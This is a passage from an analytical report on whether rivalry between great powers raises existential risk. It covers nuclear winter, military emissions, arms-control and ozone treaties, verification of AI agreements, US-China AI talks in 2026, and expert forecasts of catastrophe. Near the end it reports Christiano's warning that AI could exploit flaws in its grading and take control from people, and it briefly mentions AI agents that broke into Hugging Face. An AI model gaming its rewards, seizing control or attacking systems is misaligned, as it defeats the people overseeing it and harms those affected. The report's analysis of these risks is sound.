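In every row, hunger kills many more people than the explosions. But the figures assume that all international trade in food stops. In the smallest war, crop production falls by about 7% over the first five years. The world's food supply averages almost 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, and Xia and colleagues assume that people need about 1,900 to survive. If everyone shared this loss equally, there would still be enough food for all. Most of the 255 million deaths therefore seem to depend on whether countries with food would export it. In the largest war, production falls by about 90%, and there would not be enough food for everyone however it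 was shared.

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small nuclear weapons. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove, so there was no nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others objected that Reisner's team had modelled a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire after 40 minutes. In 2020 a team led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that with little fuel the soot stayed low and the climate hardly changed, but with much more fuel it reached the stratosphere and cooled the world for several years.

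Real fires support parts of both arguments. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and some scientists feared that the smoke would cool much of Asia. The smoke stayed low and soon washed out, but it came from separate fires, not a single firestorm. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires reached 12 kilometres, and sunlight then lifted it to 23 kilometres within two months. This confirms that soot can rise by itself once it is high enough. It remains uncertain how much soot burning cities would send to that height, and of the two cities hit by atomic bombs in 1945, only Hiroshima had a firestorm.

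The largest war in the table, in the last row, is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. It uses 4,400 weapons, but only about 4,000 of the world's warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases today, and many of those would be aimed at missile silos in open country, where there is little to burn. The war in the third row uses only 500 weapons, and if the estimates of soot are even half right, a war on that scale could starve hundreds of millions of people.

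Even in the worst case, about one billion of the study's 6.7 billion people survive, and Australia and New Zealand are among the places best able to feed themselves. This would be a global catastrophe, and crop models cannot predict whether the survivors would recover.

### Armed forces and rearmament

Armed forces also burn a great deal of fuel in peacetime. In 2022, Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility and Linsey Cottrell of the Conflict and Environment Observatory, both organisations that campaign on the subject, estimated that the world's militaries and their suppliers produce about 5.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions (range 3.3% to 7%). The range is wide because governments can choose whether to report military emissions to the UN, and they had to extrapolate from the few countries with usable data. The 5.5% estimate is roughly 15 times what data centres emit,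 though only the military figure includes supply chains.

Rearmament is likely to increase these emissions. The Conflict and Environment Observatory calculated in 2025 that planned increases in military spending by NATO members other than the United States could add 87 to 194 million tonnes a year. The upper figure is slightly more than all data centres emit now. The first three years of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine caused about 230 million tonnes of emissions, according to researchers led by Lennard de Klerk, who included fires, the rebuilding of cities and detours by airliners. That is about 0.2% of world carbon dioxide emissions over the same period, so even a large conventional war has only a small direct effect on the climate.

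### Whether a war could cut emissions

Harari argued in Cambridge that a world war would make it impossible to deal with climate change. Matthew Connelly agreed that war is terrible for the environment, but suggested that a great war might cut emissions, at least at first, by shrinking the economy. He had just heard an estimate that a blockade of Taiwan alone could cost the world about 10% of its economic output, and he said the last real progress on climate change had come during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the economy also shrank. Like Harari, he expected such a war to speed up military AI.

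Connelly is right that a war could reduce warming, but the benefit would be tiny. Emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5% in 2020 and recovered almost completely the next year. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. If a war cut the world's emissions by 10% for one year, or 4.3 billion tonnes, it would therefore prevent about 0.002°C. If it also delayed the world's move away from fossil fuels by a year, the extra emissions would cause ten times as much warming as the cut prevented, so a delay of just over five weeks would cancel the benefit.

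During the 2026 war with Iran, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, caused what the IEA called the largest energy shock in history. Partly because of the war, the Global Carbon Budget projects that emissions from oil will fall by 1.9% in 2026 and total fossil emissions by 0.4%. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range for total fossil emissions from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise. Emissions from peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia, linked to a strong El Niño, more than outweigh the projected fall, so total carbon dioxide emissions are still heading for a record.

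The war's effect on investment may matter more. IEA head Fatih Birol told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, as countries look for energy that does not have to pass through a strait. The IEA now thinks carbon dioxide emissions from energy might have peaked in 2025. But its main scenarios have changed little since the previous year, and emissions from coal, which many countries can also mine at home, are still rising slightly.

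A war between the United States and China would probably do much less for clean energy than the 2026 cutoff of Gulf oil did. Countries that lost Gulf oil could still buy Chinese solar panels, batteries and electric cars. In a war with China, many of them would lose access to the factories that make most of the world's supply.

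## What agreements between rivals have achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and both joined the treaty that is helping the ozone layer recover. These agreements seem to count against Harari's argument, which implies that rivals with no authority above them cannot cooperate well enough to deal with shared dangers, even in peacetime. Other agreements have achieved much less. The differences between the more and less successful agreements suggest what an agreement on AI would need.

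### Four agreements

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range weapons, which froze the number of missile launchers and restricted missile defences. During the missile gap, American planners had prepared for the worst they could imagine, but now each side could plan against forces it could count. Each could check the other's compliance by counting silos from satellites, and both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials denied for years that it broke the treaty, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

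The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted more of them to each missile. A country could go from one warhead to three on each of 1,000 missiles, adding 2,000 warheads, without breaking the agreement. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so later treaties that counted warheads needed inspectors on the ground. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could have missed a few warheads, but 50 hidden ones would have added only about 3% to either force, too few to change the balance.

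Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but the two governments had no binding replacement when it expired in February 2026. Arms control had made the nuclear rivalry more predictable for half a century, but it did not continue after relations broke down.

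The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap way of killing as many people. The Soviet Union had the same interest, but it signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at apparently civilian laboratories.

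In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, a count published in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) by Matthew Meselson and colleagues. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the UN Security Council. Other countries learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose American companies' secrets.

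The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out ozone-destroying chemicals used mainly in refrigerators and spray cans. It required much less of its members than the nuclear treaties did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting the chemicals would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to the United States even if no other country had cut them. Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer ones paid for their new equipment. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

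Scientists can detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Countries that signed the protocol have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

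Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress. Other countries can estimate its fossil-fuel emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but they cannot penalise it for missing the target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When countries adopted the agreement, UNEP projected that existing policies would lead to between 3°C and 3.5°C of warming by 2100. That projection has since fallen to 2.8°C. Some of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which countries would have bought anyway, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed.

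### What went with success

| Agreement | Was complying worthwhile if others complied? | Could others detect cheating? | Could others respond? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by building more | The main limits held for decades, then lapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet leaders evidently thought not | No | Hardly | Large secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, with payments to poorer countries | Yes | Yes, through trade | Near-complete phase-out |
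| Paris Agreement | Often not | Mostly | No | Slow, partial progress |

Detecting cheating was useful only when someone could respond to it. Under the nuclear treaties, a government that saw a rival exceed a missile limit could build missiles of its own, and both sides knew this in advance. The Paris Agreement has better measurements than those treaties had, but a government gains nothing by polluting more when a rival misses its climate target.

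Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and governments choose which agreements to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that countries often comply with treaties because doing so requires little more than they would have done anyway. This is partly true of the Montreal Protocol, since the United States would have gained by acting alone. An AI agreement that required companies to stop or slow profitable work would be a harder test.

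Hostility between the parties did not determine whether agreements succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they limited their missiles, and the countries that fall short under the Paris Agreement include close allies. This record contradicts the claim that a divided world cannot cooperate. It gives more support to the weaker claim that rivals can keep only agreements that are worthwhile to each of them and that they can check.

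### What inspectors would have to check in AI

Whether the United States and China would both find a limit on AI worthwhile depends on how dangerous each thinks a race is, as in the stag hunt. Even if both did, inspectors checking compliance would need to know who has the chips, what those chips are training, and which finished models people are using.

| What to verify | Methods that exist | What is missing |
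|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and export records, satellite images, power use, software that estimates a chip's location | A complete register, and chips that reliably resist tampering |
| Training runs | Companies' own reports, visits by evaluators whom a company invites | Proof that a rival government would trust and that does not reveal the model |
| Deployment | Tests of models open to the public | A way to check models used secretly inside a company or an army, or copies that people have downloaded |

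Chips are the easiest of the three because only a few factories can make the best ones, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see a building large enough to hold that many chips and the power lines that feed it. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

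Software can also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the question, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia has developed software of this kind, but customers choose whether to install it. Existing export controls operate without such checks, and smugglers evade them. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

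Training is harder to check. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots matched the records. If a forbidden run had used 1% of the chips, inspectors who examined 500 chips would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). However, inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

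*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat all six at once to hide a large violation. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify an agreement this way, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment.

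Progress in AI could also make a limit based on chips obsolete. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, few enough to hide in a factory. The 1972 agreement had a similar flaw, because it limited launchers while the rivals shifted to competing on warheads.

Inspections may also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without seeing enough to give their own side a military advantage. Counting missiles reveals little about how to build them, but an inspector who studies an AI training run closely might learn the methods that make it work, or how to break into the data centre. The United States raised much the same objection to biological weapons inspections in 2001.

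A limit on AI would also need stricter checks than a limit on nuclear warheads if a small lead could become decisive. Hiding 50 warheads gained a country almost nothing, but a country that secretly finished a superintelligence might leave its rival unable to respond. Present methods could probably detect a very large new data centre in time, but they could not reliably detect a medium-sized secret project or a legal data centre doing forbidden work.

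### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted of technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI's dangers to politics and trade. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments. Its first session was held that September as part of the regular trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

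Later that month Xi visited Washington, and both governments published the results. The White House, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), said the two sides would use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), confirms the dialogue, the November date and the channel, and adds that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

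The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese release refers only to artificial intelligence. The two governments differ more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with talks with the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss global rules and standards, Xinhua's Russian service reported.

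An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would want to know quickly whether the attack was an accident. But neither government has said what would count as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

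On 26 September, the day after Xi left, Trump rejected anything more ambitious. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he opposed working with China on AI. His reason was that "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. He announced the voluntary company accord the same day.

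By November the Trump administration sounded more open to cooperating with China on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

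The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vague. At one point Bessent spoke of "any" military decision and at another of "major" operations. If the agreement covers only major operations, armies could still let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

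China's official account of the meeting between Xi and Trump does not mention a military agreement or a new session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had promised a session by November. In that account, a Xinhua report that Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump still opposed global rules. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

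The United States and China have therefore agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything. They have published nothing that an inspector could check. This only partly fits the fourth sign of a runaway race, because the two countries have not tried to agree on a limit and so have not failed to keep one. Rivalry has still obstructed restraint quite directly, since Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason for refusing.

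### Chinese suspicion of a slowdown

Many people in China suspect that American interest in AI safety is a way to keep China behind. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls further (Asia Times, 2026). After the September summit, Wang Yi said the two countries should build on their strengths "rather than guard against each other" and should not seek "unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

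American officials have given Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. Trump said he intended to keep the American lead in AI, and Bessent said that American laboratories must keep it, in the same week that the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Amodei's September plan promised a slowdown that would not sacrifice that lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would have to slow its model development while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips.

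How governments design the limit would affect who gains from it. Suppose American AI is at level 100 on some scale and Chinese AI is at 80. If both slow to five points a year, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the agreement lasts. If they instead agree to stop at level 110, China can catch up within six years at five points a year. The United States would therefore favor the first agreement and China the second, even if both agreements reduce the danger.

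Agreements that lock in one side's lead can cause resentment. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty stopped an expensive naval race, but many Japanese officers considered their country's lower limit an insult. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that neither government will slow down, because the United States fears China would catch up and China fears falling further behind. They propose cooperation that wouldn't change the gap between the two countries. Both would gain from containing AI-related cyberattacks before these spread through shared software and supply chains, and neither would have to trust the other or hand over its best models. This is probably the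 most that present relations allow, but it would do little about the danger that the race itself produces an AI nobody can control.

### Whether a more united world would be safer

Kratsios wrote that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" over AI. The concern behind that phrase is serious, because a world authority strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project might also be strong enough to oppress everyone.

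The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for stronger global authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far mainly through luck. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large factories, but if physics had been different, anyone might have been able to make one from glass, metal and a battery.

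Bostrom argues that three features of the present world leave it exposed to a black ball. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to act, and some of the world's billions of people would always cause mass destruction if they could. Two of his examples are close to Harari's worries. In one, a new weapon gives an enormous advantage to whichever state strikes first. In the other, everyone gains a little from an activity that ruins the climate when everyone does it. Bostrom thinks the world would need much stronger global governance to solve these problems, because better policing could not. He also considers surveillance of nearly everyone as a defence against weapons that individuals could make at home. He says these measures have possible benefits that other considerations could outweigh,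 and does not claim that humanity should adopt them now.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered a world government a greater danger than a divided world. Past totalitarian regimes ended because they lost wars, because new leaders relaxed their rule after the old ones died, or because people could see that life was better elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, so only a change of leaders would remain as a check. Technology could weaken that too, for example by keeping a dictator alive for centuries or identifying opponents before they could organise. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He therefore considered a world of many independent countries an important protection.

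A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so a government that unified the world to prevent extinction could increase the total risk. If unification cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1% to 8%, the combined chance of an existential catastrophe would rise from 11% to 12%. If it raised the chance of tyranny to only 3%, the combined chance would fall to 7%. Nobody knows these numbers, and they would depend heavily on how people could remove the government's leaders.

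Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, questioned whether a single authority was needed. She had studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without private ownership or central control. The users watched one another, imposed small penalties that grew with repeated offences, and changed rules that did not work. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, companies and countries should act on emissions without waiting for a world treaty. They can try different policies and copy the best, and a mistake by one does not bind the rest. She accepted that some would take advantage of others' efforts, and that factories could move to places with weaker rules.

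Ostrom's approach suits climate change better than it suits superintelligence. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes problems where everyone's efforts add up from problems that depend on the weakest link. Climate change is the first kind, so if 60 countries cut their emissions and 40 do not, the planet still warms less. Superintelligence is the second kind if one careless laboratory can release an AI that nobody can stop, because 99 careful ones could not make up for it. Ostrom's approach could still help with AI by showing which tests and safeguards work, but somebody would have to make sure that the most careless developer adopted them.

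Even a weakest-link problem does not necessarily require a world government. Smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it, yet countries eradicated it by 1980, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Each country kept its own government and accepted outside checks for one narrow purpose. An AI inspectorate with similarly narrow powers would carry much less of the danger Caplan describes than Bostrom's worldwide surveillance would. A single AI project run by all the major powers would end the race between them, but it would carry more of that danger than an inspectorate, because whoever gained control of it would have no rival able to resist.

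## What experts and forecasters think the probabilities are

There are no past existential catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one, so researchers have asked people who study AI, nuclear weapons or forecasting for their best judgment. Few people have tried to estimate how much rivalry between nations adds to the risk, though Harari's argument depends more on that than on the overall level of risk.

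### The main estimates

The best-known individual estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. He considered AI the largest risk, at one in ten, according to Rose Hadshar's comparison of his estimates with later ones. He put climate change and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 each, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

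In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" debated their estimates in teams. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly near-term political and economic ones. The organisers defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are now mainly of historical interest. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's totals for all causes.

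The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), received answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045.

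The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about two possible futures for AI in 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

The table gives the median answer for each group. Dashes mark estimates that these sources do not give.

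| Who (year) | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | – | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | – | 1% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | – | – | – |
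| Tournament experts (2022) | Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | – | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | – | 9% |
| LEAP experts (2026), slow AI progress | Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – |
| LEAP experts (2026), rapid AI progress | Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |
| Nuclear experts (2024) | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | 5% | – | – |
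| Superforecasters (2024) | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | 1% | – | – |

The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Their figures imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

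There is only one estimate for climate change, which is a serious gap in the evidence for Harari's claim. Even that figure could mislead if ecological damage is dangerous mainly because it makes other catastrophes more likely. A nuclear war that began over failed harvests might appear in the nuclear column, even though climate change helped cause it.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

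The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups heard each other's reasons over four months of discussion, but neither materially changed its views.

The teams that argued for a low risk said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. The teams that argued for a higher risk thought people would hand those systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently. They also thought an AI might need to succeed only once.

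A follow-up survey shows that part of the disagreement is about timing. Hadshar gives these median estimates of the chance of human extinction. The first row is for extinction caused by AI, while the other two assume only that AGI exists by 2070.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

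The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row but little more than twice theirs in the last. Superforecasters seem to think a disaster is less likely and would be slower. Only about 20 experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

People who fear AI are also more likely to become experts on its dangers, which would raise the experts' estimates whether or not the fear is justified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before the event began. AI researchers had given 5% in answer to nearly the same question. But those researchers are not ideal judges of the risk either, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had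 little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models to estimate that risk. Nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were presumably trained on much of the same writing, including these surveys, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

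### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of their question. When they asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median estimate was 5%, whether or not they limited the question to the next 100 years. When they named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

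The choice of average matters even more. A minority of researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean answer to the first version to 16.2%. The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model of a race is close to that mean but three times the median.

People who rarely deal with small probabilities are especially easy to influence. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of several hundred thousand, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

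Estimates can also vary with what counts as an AI catastrophe. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They gave a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by the same year if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid.

### What a good record shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains.

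The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had raised their expectations more. These forecasts may still be too cautious. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

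The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that does not prove their estimates of extinction risk were too low. When they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%. Their main reason for optimism was evidently something other than slow technology, and none of the 38 questions could test that reason.

Later events will hardly show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is the right chance of extinction by 2100. Extinction would leave nobody to check, and survival is very likely on either estimate. If humanity survives, someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should still give the experts' figure a 49% chance of being right.

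Nuclear forecasts have the same problem. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a review that found no good evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good at long-term forecasting.

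The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. However, the superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Their higher scores could therefore reflect familiarity with one another's views rather than skill at predicting the future.

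### Warnings of a takeover and a sceptical view

Some researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warn that AI could take control away from people altogether. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that AI could learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

This warning is difficult to compare with the surveys. A takeover could kill less than a tenth of humanity, and so not count as a catastrophe in the LEAP questions. The warning is also expressed in words, which are harder to compare than numbers. Williams and colleagues mention a study in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

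Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and argue that its effects will take decades to arrive because people and organisations change slowly. They also think people can keep control of it.

Their argument is more convincing about hospitals and government offices than about AI companies, which already use AI to write most of their code. If Christiano is right to worry, a takeover could begin inside an AI company before the rest of society has adapted.

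### How much a war, a race or an agreement would change the odds

Williams and colleagues provide the clearest estimates of how war would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Their median participant expected a war between Russia and NATO to triple the risk, and the median expert put the chance of such a war at 5%. Experts thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 was more likely, at 25%, and expected it to roughly double the risk.

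The Taiwan figures imply that the risk of catastrophe is three times as high with an invasion as without one. If the overall risk is 5% and an invasion raises it to 10%, then a 25% chance of invasion accounts for half of the overall risk (0.25 × 10% = 2.5%). The risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%. This calculation combines medians that may come from different people, and a catastrophe here could mean the death of as little as 0.1% of humanity. Still, the result supports Harari's view that conflict between great powers is a major source of danger.

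A newer survey suggests that fear of a war over Taiwan is growing. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues asked nearly 450 specialists what the world might look like in ten years. Semafor reports that 70% predicted a conflict over Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier. These figures are the share of specialists who expect a conflict, not the probability of one. All of them could predict a conflict even if each thought the chance was only 51%.

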